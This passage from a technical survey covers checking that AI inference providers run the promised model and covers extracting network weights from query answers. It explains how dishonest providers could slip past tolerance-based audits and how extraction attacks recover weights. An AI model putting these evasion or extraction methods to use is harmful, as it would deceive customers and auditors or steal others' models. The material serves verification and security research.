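This works only if the auditor can repeat the computation exactly. Cankaya also tested reruns on a different type of processor without the emulator. The wrong quantisation format produced differences 21 to 27 times as large as those caused by the change of hardware, and the wrong attention method 5 to 10 times as large. The wrong batch size or tensor-parallel split was undetectable.

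Even an exact rerun can't detect some changes in batch size or hardware. In Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect on reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Two kinds of H100 also matched the newer H200, so the signature can identify a family of chips but not always the exact chip model.

Customers who want repeatable answers would prefer batch-invariant kernels, but these kernels remove the evidence of batch size that an auditor could use to look for hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that operators might have to use kernels whose results depend on whatever the auditor wants to check.

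The emulator also shows that one machine can reproduce another's rounding. A match is therefore good evidence of which calculation the operator performed but doesn't prove which chip performed it. Emulation is probably too slow for a whole service, though it could work for a few selected replies.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Rerunning a model may be too expensive for a client. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), Gensyn's system, uses refereed delegation, in which the client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the results if they agree. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, finds out which provider is wrong.

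The method relies on the fact that two computations with the same start and different ends must separate at some step. Suppose two providers return different 500-token replies:

- They send hashes of the model's state after each token, which first differ at token 213.
- For that token, they send a hash for every operation in the model. The first difference is at operation 641.
- Both reveal the details of that operation, including the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

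If the providers describe different operations, the referee checks the model's specification. If they list different inputs, the referee traces the disputed input back to a result that both had already accepted. The referee has to recompute the operation only if they agree on the inputs but not on the output. Even the largest operations can be broken into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory. The hashes form a tree, as in a commitment to weights, so a provider can't change its account of the computation between stages.

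Arun and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for training, where saving the model after every step would be impractical. The providers save it at intervals and repeat only the disputed part with more frequent saves. If they divide each disputed stretch into 20 parts, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

The result is correct if at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, there is no dispute and the client accepts a false result. Two providers that rent the same data centre might also make the same mistake.

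Honest providers with different hardware must get identical bits, or the referee would find one of them guilty. Gensyn's RepOps library therefore performs additions in the same order on all supported processors. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum, so the processor can compute many entries at once as long as it adds each entry's terms in that order.

RepOps increased the running time of Llama 3.1 8B by 98% on an A100. For a model with one billion weights, the increase was 58% on an A100 and 218% on the older T4. Running the 8B model with RepOps on two providers takes about four times as much compute as a single ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compared this with cryptographic proofs that took at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation being proved. FlashProve has since brought that multiple below 100, so the advantage of using two providers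 is now closer to twentyfold.

Even that may be too generous, because RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, which is usually much slower than the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that commercial services use. Arun and colleagues chose 32-bit arithmetic because more processors follow the same standard for it. RepOps also runs on only one processor at a time, so it can't handle the largest models.

### Who can rerun the model

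Exact checking still depends heavily on Nvidia. Cankaya tested no other manufacturer's chips, but expects the method to work on AMD's chips because other researchers have already worked out how those chips add numbers. An auditor checking replies from before an upgrade would also need the old software, and either the old processors or an emulator for them.

Random sampling limits the cost of reruns. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

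1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%, however many replies the operator produces. Cankaya estimates that an ordinary server processor could recompute about 1,000 such replies a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, before allowing for the emulator's overhead. If that overhead slows the work by a factor of at least ten, recomputing 3,200 replies in a day would take about 30 processors. Longer texts and larger samples would raise that to thousands.

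The 3,200 replies in this estimate come from 50 batches of 64. If the operator cheats on whole batches, the replies count as only 50 independent samples, and the probability of catching the operator falls to about 5%. The auditor could avoid this by choosing each reply from a different batch, since the content of the other requests in the batch doesn't affect the result.

Even with sampling, a rerun needs the complete weights and the user's prompt. This works for an open model if the user agrees to share the prompt, but the owner of a closed model would have to trust the auditor with the weights it wants to protect. The referee in Verde sees only the data for one operation, but every provider has the whole model. FlashProve takes far more computing time than a rerun but keeps the weights secret from the auditor.

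A provider could house the auditor's computer on its own premises and let it send out only the result of each check. The auditor would still handle private prompts, and customers would have to trust the auditor's result.

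## Checking inference within a tolerance

To repeat a computation bit for bit, a verifier needs the provider's exact software and either the same kind of chip or an emulator of it. A looser check lets the verifier rerun an open model on other hardware and accept small numerical differences. The verifier rejects the provider's reply only if the differences are larger than rounding alone would cause.

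### Comparing the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for networks in which strangers sell computing time and pay a penalty if they fail an audit. It is a locality-sensitive hash like NeuralHash, but it summarises activations instead of pictures.

Rounding affects small activations most. A model repeatedly adds each layer's output to a running list of activations, and when two numbers nearly cancel, the small result is mostly rounding error. Ong and colleagues generated 2,000 replies with Llama 3.1 8B and recomputed the activations at the 2,048th token. They compared each activation's exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its size. Among the 64 largest activations, 99.2% had the same exponent both times, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

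TOPLOC therefore keeps only the 128 largest activations of the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Storing each position and value directly would take six bytes. Instead, the provider fits a polynomial through the 128 points and sends its coefficients. With two activations and arithmetic modulo 97, this works as follows:

- The provider's largest activations are 40 at position 5 and 61 at position 12. The line P(x) = 25 + 3x passes through both points, so the provider sends 25 and 3.
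- The verifier recomputes the layer and finds 40 at position 5 and 62 at position 12. The line gives 40 and 61, so the values differ by 0 and 1.
- If the verifier's second activation were at position 30, the line would give 18, which is unrelated to any activation.

A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC also replaces each position with its remainder modulo a number that keeps the remainders distinct. Storing this number takes two more bytes, for a total of 258. Storing all the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes, about 1,000 times as much.

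The verifier compares the exponents first and then the mantissas, which hold the digits. In BF16, 24.5 and 24.625 have the same exponent, and their mantissas are 68 and 69 on a scale from 0 to 127. The neighbouring values 31.875 and 32 have different exponents, so some honest pairs will not match. The check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the mean mantissa difference is above 10 or the median is above 8.

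### Which substitutions TOPLOC detects

Ong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and INTELLECT-1, which has ten billion weights. They added the 70-billion-weight Llama to compare models.

| What the provider changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A100 or RTX 4090, one or two 4090s, three attention kernels | Always passed |
| A different model | Never passed |
| A hidden instruction, such as always praising tacos | Never passed |
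| 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit | Never passed |
| 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | Always passed |
| 8-bit floating point instead of 16-bit | Small margin in early tests |
| Compressed memory of earlier tokens (the KV cache) | Not tested |

Ong and colleagues describe no errors in 2,000 replies as 100% accuracy, but the true error rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1,500 wrong results in a million checks. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the results for attention kernels and precision, so those two tests don't independently confirm the thresholds.

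The thresholds leave a lot of slack. The check allows 90 exponents to differ, but at most 28 did in the honest runs. The substitutions near the limit, 8-bit arithmetic and a compressed KV cache, are also the ones a provider is most likely to make, because they save money without changing the replies much. Ong and colleagues think 8-bit arithmetic may be reliably detectable only if the provider and the verifier use the same hardware and attention kernel.

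Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, attribute TOPLOC's missed detections to its use of a single threshold for all models. When they trained a separate detector for each setting, they could detect 4-bit quantisation and an 8-bit KV cache from TOPLOC's fingerprints. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the provider's list and its own. The provider knows the matrix, but it still needs the correct activations to compute the correct list.

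The next table gives the bytes per token that each method needed to detect an 8-bit KV cache at an AUC of 0.999, with false alarms limited to 1%. AUC is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for chance.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both parties on H200s | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both parties on H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

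For Qwen, Activation-DiFR needed about 26 times as much data when the hardware changed. A tolerant check can handle different chips, but each one it allows for makes small substitutions harder to detect.

### Checking the choice of tokens

Matching activations don't show which model generated the text. A provider could generate the reply with a small model, then run the promised model on that reply to get matching activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap in TOPLOC, and FlashProve's looser policy has it too.

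Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a provider still has to run the correct model, and so doesn't avoid the computation it wanted to avoid. This is only partly true, because a model uses less compute to read a finished text than to write one. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that reading is often three to five times as fast, and Ong and colleagues say up to 100 times. If the small model takes a tenth as much compute to run as the correct one, and reading takes between a fifth and a third as much as writing, the provider uses 30% to 43% of the compute an honest provider would.

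Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the sampling. Many serving programs, including vLLM, sample a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier share the random seed, they add the same noise:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
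| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The verifier expects B. If the reply contains A instead, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it contains C, the gap is 2.1, which is much harder to explain. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages the gaps over many tokens. The provider sends only the reply.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models in nine configurations each, using about a million tokens per configuration. Honest machines chose the same token more than 98% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens, and an 8-bit KV cache after 1,000 to 5,000. It needs this many tokens because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, and a matching token provides no evidence.

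### Cheating inside the tolerance

A simpler test, which needs no shared seed, uses cross-entropy to measure how improbable the reply's tokens are under the correct model. A provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random sampling is. Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature of two altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with 4-bit weights and one with an 8-bit KV cache, until their average cross-entropy matched the original's. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

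This is good evidence for using the seed, but the attack targeted the weaker test. A provider could optimise against Token-DiFR's own score, for example by using the cheaper model until the average gap nears the threshold and then switching back to the correct one. It would have to run the correct model to measure the gap, which would reduce its savings.

Mixing the two models makes cheating harder to detect even without such tuning. If only a tenth of the replies come from the 4-bit model, the average gap rises by a tenth as much. Detecting a shift ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many tokens, so a test that needed 300 tokens would need about 30,000. The result also applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which replies are false. Changing a few words is easier to hide, because two honest machines may already disagree on up to ten tokens in a reply of 500.

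Checking within a tolerance also requires deciding which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to treat as noise and left Hugging Face out of their main baseline for that model. Even then, differences between GPUs hid both a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 and a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Averages that gave more weight to rare large gaps restored good detection, as did matching the provider's hardware.

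Sable and FlashProve's exact policy don't have this problem, because any wrong token makes the claim false and the proof bounds the chance of accepting a false claim. A statistical test bounds the error only for the kinds of cheating its designers measured.

### Following random paths

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, spare the verifier from rerunning the model. Someone trustworthy first publishes a commitment to the correct weights. For each reply, the provider commits to every activation in the computation, known as the trace. The verifier then follows one random path back through the model:

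- The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
- The verifier recomputes the neuron. If the incoming activations are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and −1, a ReLU neuron must equal ReLU(6 − 4) = 2.
- The verifier picks one of the incoming neurons at random and repeats the check, until the path reaches the prompt.

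Checking isolated neurons works less well than checking a path, because related models behave almost identically in their early layers. A path always includes late layers and connects the output to a prompt that the client knows.

The security argument has two conditions. Suppose the provider runs a substitute model and commits to its real trace.

- Trace separation: with probability at least 1 − ε₁, if the two models' outputs differ by at least δ, their traces differ by at least δ′.
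- A good test: the verifier accepts a trace that differs by at least δ′ with probability at most ε₂.

The chance of accepting a substitute's output that is at least δ from the correct one is then at most ε₁ + ε₂. No theorem gives ε₁ or ε₂ for real networks, so Anchuri and colleagues estimate them by experiment.

The first experiment used two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained to distinguish dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths each, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. The language-model experiment used the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 short texts. The average difference between them grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

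The method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace of Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof for the same model. But the data for one path reveal some of the weights and take up about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof.

### Changing one neuron

The verifier only checks whether each neuron on the path follows from the previous layer. It never sees the honest activations, so it can't directly test the measured differences between them and the substitute's activations.

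Suppose an attacker changes one neuron in a middle layer and computes all the later layers correctly from the changed value. Every later activation may differ from the honest trace, but only one neuron fails the check. In a layer of N neurons, a random path visits that neuron with probability 1/N, which is 0.024% for a layer of 4,096 neurons, as in Llama-2-7B. To catch the attacker with 99% probability, the verifier would need about 19,000 paths, or roughly 64 gigabytes of data.

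Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the 1/N limit and leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They suggest checking several paths, or focusing on the neurons where tampering has the most effect.

They also tried more elaborate forgeries. In one attack on Llama-2-7B, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted early activations to fit the false output. The average difference between forged and honest activations along a path was always at least 0.031. Another attack worked backwards through a small network that classifies irises. None of its 120 forgeries came within 0.001 of the honest values at every layer, but about 12% came within 0.01 and 73% within 0.1.

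The verifier therefore needs a tight tolerance, but rounding limits how tight it can be. Anchuri and colleagues consider 0.0001 reasonable for the small network, but in the 16-bit format they used for Llama, numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart.

### Repeating the audit

Anchuri and colleagues argue that a weak test can be enough if the verifier repeats it and the provider faces a penalty. If each audit has a 10% chance of detecting a dishonest provider, the chance that 44 independent audits detect it at least once is

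1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%.

This assumes that the provider cheats every time. If it cheats on only a tenth of its replies, the chance of catching it falls to 1% per audit, and it takes 459 audits to raise that chance to 99%. Repeated audits can't protect an individual reply, since each false one has a 90% chance of passing its own audit. They also don't help against a substitute that always stays within the tolerance.

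False alarms add up in the same way. If an honest provider fails 1% of audits, it has a 36% chance of failing at least one of 44 audits. The verifier could wait for three failures before accusing anyone. This would reduce the honest provider's risk of being accused to about 1%, but the chance of catching the dishonest one would fall from 99% to 83%.

Fines reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose the verifier audits 1% of replies and detects 10% of the false ones it audits. The provider is then caught for one false reply in 1,000, so a fine of more than 1,000 times the gain per reply makes cheating unprofitable. Such fines are hard to justify unless false alarms are extremely rare.

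The provider must also commit to its trace before it learns which path the verifier will choose. Sable's soundness error is tiny, so its prover can compute its own challenges by hashing. With a weaker test, a provider could keep making trivial changes to a false trace until the hash selected a path that didn't expose it. Even if the test caught 99% of false traces, this would take only about 100 attempts.

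### Test tokens in a private prompt

A provider that can't read the prompt can't tell which parts are a test. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses this in two protocols for models with public weights. In the first, the client inserts three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted or secret-shared prompt. The model processes them separately from the real prompt, so they don't affect the reply. The client then compares the scores at those positions with scores that a trusted party computed in advance.

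The comparison adds up the absolute differences between all the scores. The table shows the largest total for honest runs and the smallest total for each substitution:

| Change | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Different batch size (honest) | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
| Slight compression of the weight matrices | 833 | 7,223 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 3,499 | 8,746 |

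The recommended threshold of 15 to 20 is far below the value for every substitution. But the honest runs varied only the batch size, so an honest provider using a different type of chip might exceed the threshold.

The larger weakness is that the provider can skip part of the work. With 100 real tokens and three test tokens, a provider that skips one token at random avoids the test tokens 97% of the time. The second protocol therefore also adds one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens. A small predictor, trained in advance, tries to recognise the pattern in the model's output at each position. A provider that skips a token and guesses the pattern succeeds at most 1% of the time.

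The predictor was about 99% accurate on a Llama model with one billion weights, and the noise did not make the model's predictions worse. But the protocol accepts a reply only if the predictor is right at every position. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). The client could allow a few errors, but that would let the provider skip a few tokens.

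With SIGMA as the private-inference system, the second protocol took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B on an A100, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. For 100 tokens, the times were 38 minutes and about ten hours. The claim that the method is about 15 times as fast as zero-knowledge proofs comes from this comparison. That advantage has since disappeared, because Sable beats zkLLM by a wider margin, although it doesn't hide the prompt. For clients who also want privacy, Gupta and colleagues' verifiable two-server protocol is much faster than SIGMA. Both require that the servers don't collude.

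### Where a statistical check is enough

Many faults in language-model services are accidental, so no one has tuned them to stay below a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that often stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English prompts. The company took weeks to notice it. They also cite tests of outside companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time. Token-DiFR suits such problems because they affect many replies and the check adds no overhead for the provider.

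Customers can already use this check on open models with greedy decoding, which needs no shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B this way. However, a dishonest company could run the correct model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else. Checking ordinary traffic therefore requires providers to let customers set the seed and to disclose how they sample.

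TOPLOC and both DiFR methods also require the verifier to have the model's weights, so a company with a closed model can use these methods to check its own servers, but its customers can't.

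## Recovering a model's weights from its answers

A company that keeps a model's weights secret still reveals information about them, because every answer depends on the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats recovering weights from answers as a problem in cryptanalysis. A network with secret weights resembles a cipher with a secret key, and in both cases the attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs.

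Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, whereas people design neural networks for accuracy. A good cipher, like a hash, gives an unrelated output when one input bit changes. In a ReLU network, a small change to the input usually changes the output in proportion, and the weights determine the ratio.

### One neuron

The simplest case is a network with a single neuron:

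f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x + b)

Suppose a = 2, w = (3, −1) and b = −6. The attacker doesn't know these values but can enter any real numbers and read the exact output.

- With x₂ = 0, the output is 0 at x₁ = 0 and does not change for small steps. At x₁ = 4 it is 12, with a slope of 6. A line with that slope reaches 0 at x₁ = 2, so the kink is there.
- At (4, 0), on the active side, raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output from 12 to 12.6, and raising x₂ by 0.1 changes it to 11.8. The slopes are 6 and −2, so a·w = (6, −2).
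- The sum inside the ReLU is zero at the kink, so 6 × 2 − 2 × 0 + a·b = 0, and a·b = −12.

The attacker now has ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ − 12), which equals the original function everywhere. They know w only up to scale and cannot learn more from any query, because 2·ReLU(z) and ReLU(2z) are the same function.

Larger networks have the same symmetry. A network's outputs stay the same if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by that constant, or if the neurons of a layer are reordered along with their connections. A thief therefore doesn't need to find out which of these equivalent versions the original uses. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues judge a copy by its outputs. They call it (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if its outputs are within ε of the original's on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

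### Several neurons and layers

When the model has more neurons, the attacker measures the slopes on both sides of a kink and subtracts them. Only one neuron switches on at a typical kink, so the contributions of the others cancel. With 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) added to the example, the slopes near (2, 0) change across the kink from 5 to 11 along x₁ and from 5 to 3 along x₂. The differences are again 6 and −2.

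However, subtracting the slopes on either side of the kink doesn't reveal which side is active. The slope of ReLU(z) goes from 0 to 1 as z increases, and the slope of ReLU(−z) goes from −1 to 0, so both rise by 1. The attacker still has to find each neuron's sign, and a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of signs.

After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. At any input, about half of the first layer's neurons output zero, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights attached to them. The attacker fills these gaps by combining measurements from several kinks. If one kink gives (2, 4, ?, 6) and another gives (1, 2, 5, ?), the first two entries have the same ratio, which suggests that both kinks belong to the same neuron. Doubling the second list and merging the two gives (2, 4, 10, 6).

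### From one hidden layer to eight

Fefferman proved in 1994 that a sigmoid network's outputs determine its weights, apart from such symmetries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models, such as logistic regressions, from online prediction services.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a network for recognising handwritten digits, with about 100,000 weights, in under an hour. They used about three million queries, or 30 per weight, and the copy's worst-case error was about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A smaller network with two hidden layers took about 370,000 queries, and the error was below 10⁻¹². The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can enter any real numbers, and receives the full output of a network running in 64-bit arithmetic. In general, the attack has to try every combination of signs in a layer, which limited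 the deeper networks to a few tens of neurons per layer after the first.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced that search with a method called the neuron wiggle. Starting at a kink, the attacker nudges the input both ways along a line that affects the target neuron much more than the others. The ReLU blocks the neuron's change on its inactive side, so the side where the output changes more is probably the active one. Repeating this at 200 kinks usually determines the neuron's sign. Shamir, a co-author, later used similar nudges to recover keys from ciphers implemented as neural networks.

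They tested the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. The wiggle alone got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong, and all ten were among the results marked as doubtful. Two other methods got every sign right in the first two layers and the last. The reported time of about half an hour is a projection for a computer with 256 cores. It covers only finding the signs, because they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the weights up to sign.

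Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that nobody could do this first step in a network of that depth. Earlier attacks stalled after the third hidden layer, and one failed to recover the fourth layer of a narrow network in over 36 hours. One cause is a shortage of equations. If only two neurons of the first layer are active near a kink, all later layers depend on two numbers there. The attacker then gets at most two independent equations for a later neuron, even if that neuron has three unknown weights.

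Liu and colleagues combine the equations from different kinks. Suppose that, after scaling, one kink gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ + w₃ = 5, and another gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ − w₃ = 1. Together they give w₂ = 3 and w₃ = 2. In the fourth layer of a test network, only about 6% of kinks gave enough equations on their own, but combining them in pairs made at least 90% usable. Liu and colleagues also filter out kinks from deeper layers, which earlier attacks could misclassify as kinks in the target layer.

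| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One, with 128 neurons | 100,480 | All weights |
| Carlini and colleagues | Two, with 40 and 20 neurons | 4,020 | All weights |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Eight, with 256 neurons each | 1,249,802 | Signs only |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight, with 8 neurons each | Roughly 7,000 and 25,000 | Almost all weights |

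The attack in the last row is the first complete attack to run in polynomial time. Its copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space, making them much less accurate than the 2020 copies of shallow networks.

### Using only labels

The 2020 attack fails if a classifier returns only the most likely class, and Carlini and colleagues suggested withholding the scores as a defence. By the end of 2024, two groups had published attacks that need only the most likely class.

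The label changes where two classes have equal scores. In a ReLU network this boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on. Suppose the label is A whenever x₂ > 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1). The boundary stays at x₂ = 0 until x₁ = 1 and then rises with a slope of 2. The attacker can find its height at any x₁ by binary search, using about 30 labels for nine decimal digits. Repeating this at different values of x₁ lets the attacker locate the bend and measure the slope. The attacker can't learn the overall scale of the scores, because multiplying all of them by 5 never changes a label.

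According to Liu and colleagues, one label-only attack recovered the fourth hidden layer of a single network only because that layer was much narrower than its input (strongly contractive). Ito, Miura and Todo also question the claimed running time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Later work on this version of the problem includes *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

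### The last layer of a language model

In 2024, Carlini and a larger group recovered the last layer of commercial language models without using kinks. This layer computes the token scores from a list of activations that is much shorter than the vocabulary. With a single activation and the weights (1, 2, −1), an activation of 3 gives the scores (3, 6, −3) and an activation of 5 gives (5, 10, −5), so every answer is a multiple of (1, 2, −1). With two activations, every answer is a weighted sum of two fixed lists, and each further activation adds another list to the sum.

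An attacker who collects enough answers can therefore learn the model's width by counting the independent lists. The lists also determine the last layer's weights, up to an unknown mixing of its inputs. The attack only requires the last layer to be linear, so the earlier layers can use ReLU or a smooth function.

The attack cost less than $20 for each of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and showed that they were 1,024 and 2,048 activations wide. The service displayed only a few of the highest probabilities, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the group could get it to display any token. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The method reveals nothing about the weights of the earlier layers.

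### Rounding, depth and size

NC State (2025) introduced its researchers' work on defences by noting, correctly, that language models such as ChatGPT are also neural networks. But Llama 3 8B has about 6,400 times as many weights as the largest network in the table, and the experiment on that network recovered only signs.

Making a network larger slows the attacks but doesn't stop them, because the number of queries and the running time now grow polynomially with size. Depth reduces the attacker's control over later layers. In the classifier with eight hidden layers, the attacker chooses 3,072 input numbers, but near a typical input, changing them can move the third layer's 256 outputs in only about 71 independent directions. In deeper layers, this number levels off at about 68.

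Rounding seems to be the more basic obstacle, and depth makes it worse. Carlini and colleagues measured slopes with very small steps, which left errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights. Without correction, the errors grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can prevent recovery of the third. They reduced the errors by locating the kinks again more precisely. Liu and colleagues improved the precision further but still consider floating-point error the main limit.

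Commercial models mostly use 16-bit formats, which are too coarse to register a change of 10⁻⁶ in an input of 0.6. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the polynomial-time attacks do not apply to its own test models, which are larger convolutional networks in 16-bit arithmetic. It also describes a partial workaround in which an attacker near the hardware uses electromagnetic emissions to tell which ReLUs are active.

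Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed two further difficulties with language models as open problems. The models use the transformer architecture, and they accept text, so an attacker can't change a token by a millionth. Many current models also use smooth functions, which have no kinks.

Researchers are removing these assumptions one at a time. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a variant of ReLU with a second slope for negative inputs, and a paper at the Crypto 2026 conference covers non-linear activation functions more generally. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who don't know how the network is laid out. Another group has studied attention, the central operation in transformers. An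 attack on one component is still far from recovering a complete language model through a text interface.

### Limiting the answers

Rounding the output seems an easy defence, because the attacks depend on digits that customers rarely need. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this on tiny networks in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT. Rounding to N bits means rounding to multiples of 2¹⁻ᴺ, which is about 0.00003 for N = 16.

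| Bits kept | Average relative error from rounding | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Negligible | 8 of 9 | Not tested |
| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | Not reported | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The adapted attack takes longer steps. Suppose the true slope is 6 and the service rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.01. A step of 0.0001 changes the output by 0.0006, which rounding usually hides. A step of 1 changes it by 6, and rounding can shift this by at most 0.01, so the attacker learns the slope to within 0.01. The method fails when the straight segments between kinks are too short for such a step.

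Noman and colleagues counted a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the size of a typical output, which means many of these successes are rough copies. In their only run on a network with two hidden layers, the attack succeeded at 8 bits with an error of about 11%. So 8 bits does not protect every network, although they conclude that it is safe. One run is too few to tell how often the attack succeeds at 8 bits.

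The adapted attack also needs far more queries. For a network with about 3,300 parameters, it used 12.2 million queries at 18 bits, or roughly 3,700 per parameter. A limit on queries would therefore make rounding more effective, although Noman and colleagues did not test one. If each account were limited to 10,000 queries a day, the original attack on the digit classifier would take about 300 days with one account, but only about three with 100 accounts.

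Random noise has a similar effect to rounding. As with CKKS, an attacker can average the noise away by repeating a query, unless the noise is always the same for a given input. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes about a million repetitions. Even if the noise is fixed for each input, the attacker may be able to average over nearby inputs.

The number of top scores that the service returns does not significantly affect the complexity of the attack on PReLU networks, so withholding some scores gives little protection against it. Withholding all scores hides the model's confidence from customers who need to know it. This makes extraction harder, but the label-only attacks show that extraction is still possible.

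Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, present what they call the first defence designed against these attacks. It leaves the answers alone and changes the training to make neurons in the same layer more alike, which makes it harder for an attacker to match partial results. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack on this defence.

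### What secrecy can rest on

No known theorem shows that the weights of a useful network are hard to recover from chosen queries. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that deciding whether a network of three neurons fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works in every case. But their result assumes the examples are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which inputs to send to a service.

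Strictly limiting the information in each answer gives a firmer guarantee. A service that returns only tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000 reveals at most 17 bits per token. Eight billion 16-bit weights contain 128 billion bits. If these bits were all independent, an attacker would need at least 7.5 billion tokens to recover them exactly by any method. The bound is much weaker against an attacker who wants only an approximate copy. It also grows only in proportion to the size of the model, whereas each extra key bit doubles the work of breaking a cipher.

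Encrypting the queries doesn't protect the weights from the client. In a CKKS service, the client decrypts the model's numerical output, which could be what an extraction attack needs. The operator can't read the queries, so it can't check them for suspicious patterns. Carlini and colleagues criticise private-inference research for assuming that a network's outputs reveal little about its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit, because they hide everything except the output.

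The secrecy of a large language model's weights behind a text interface currently depends on discrete inputs, low-precision arithmetic, limited outputs and the model's size. Engineers chose most of these features for other reasons, and nobody has proved that together they prevent extraction. They also do little to stop a competitor from training its own model on the answers, which can copy much of the original's behavior without recovering any of its weights.

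## Protecting weights on someone else's hardware

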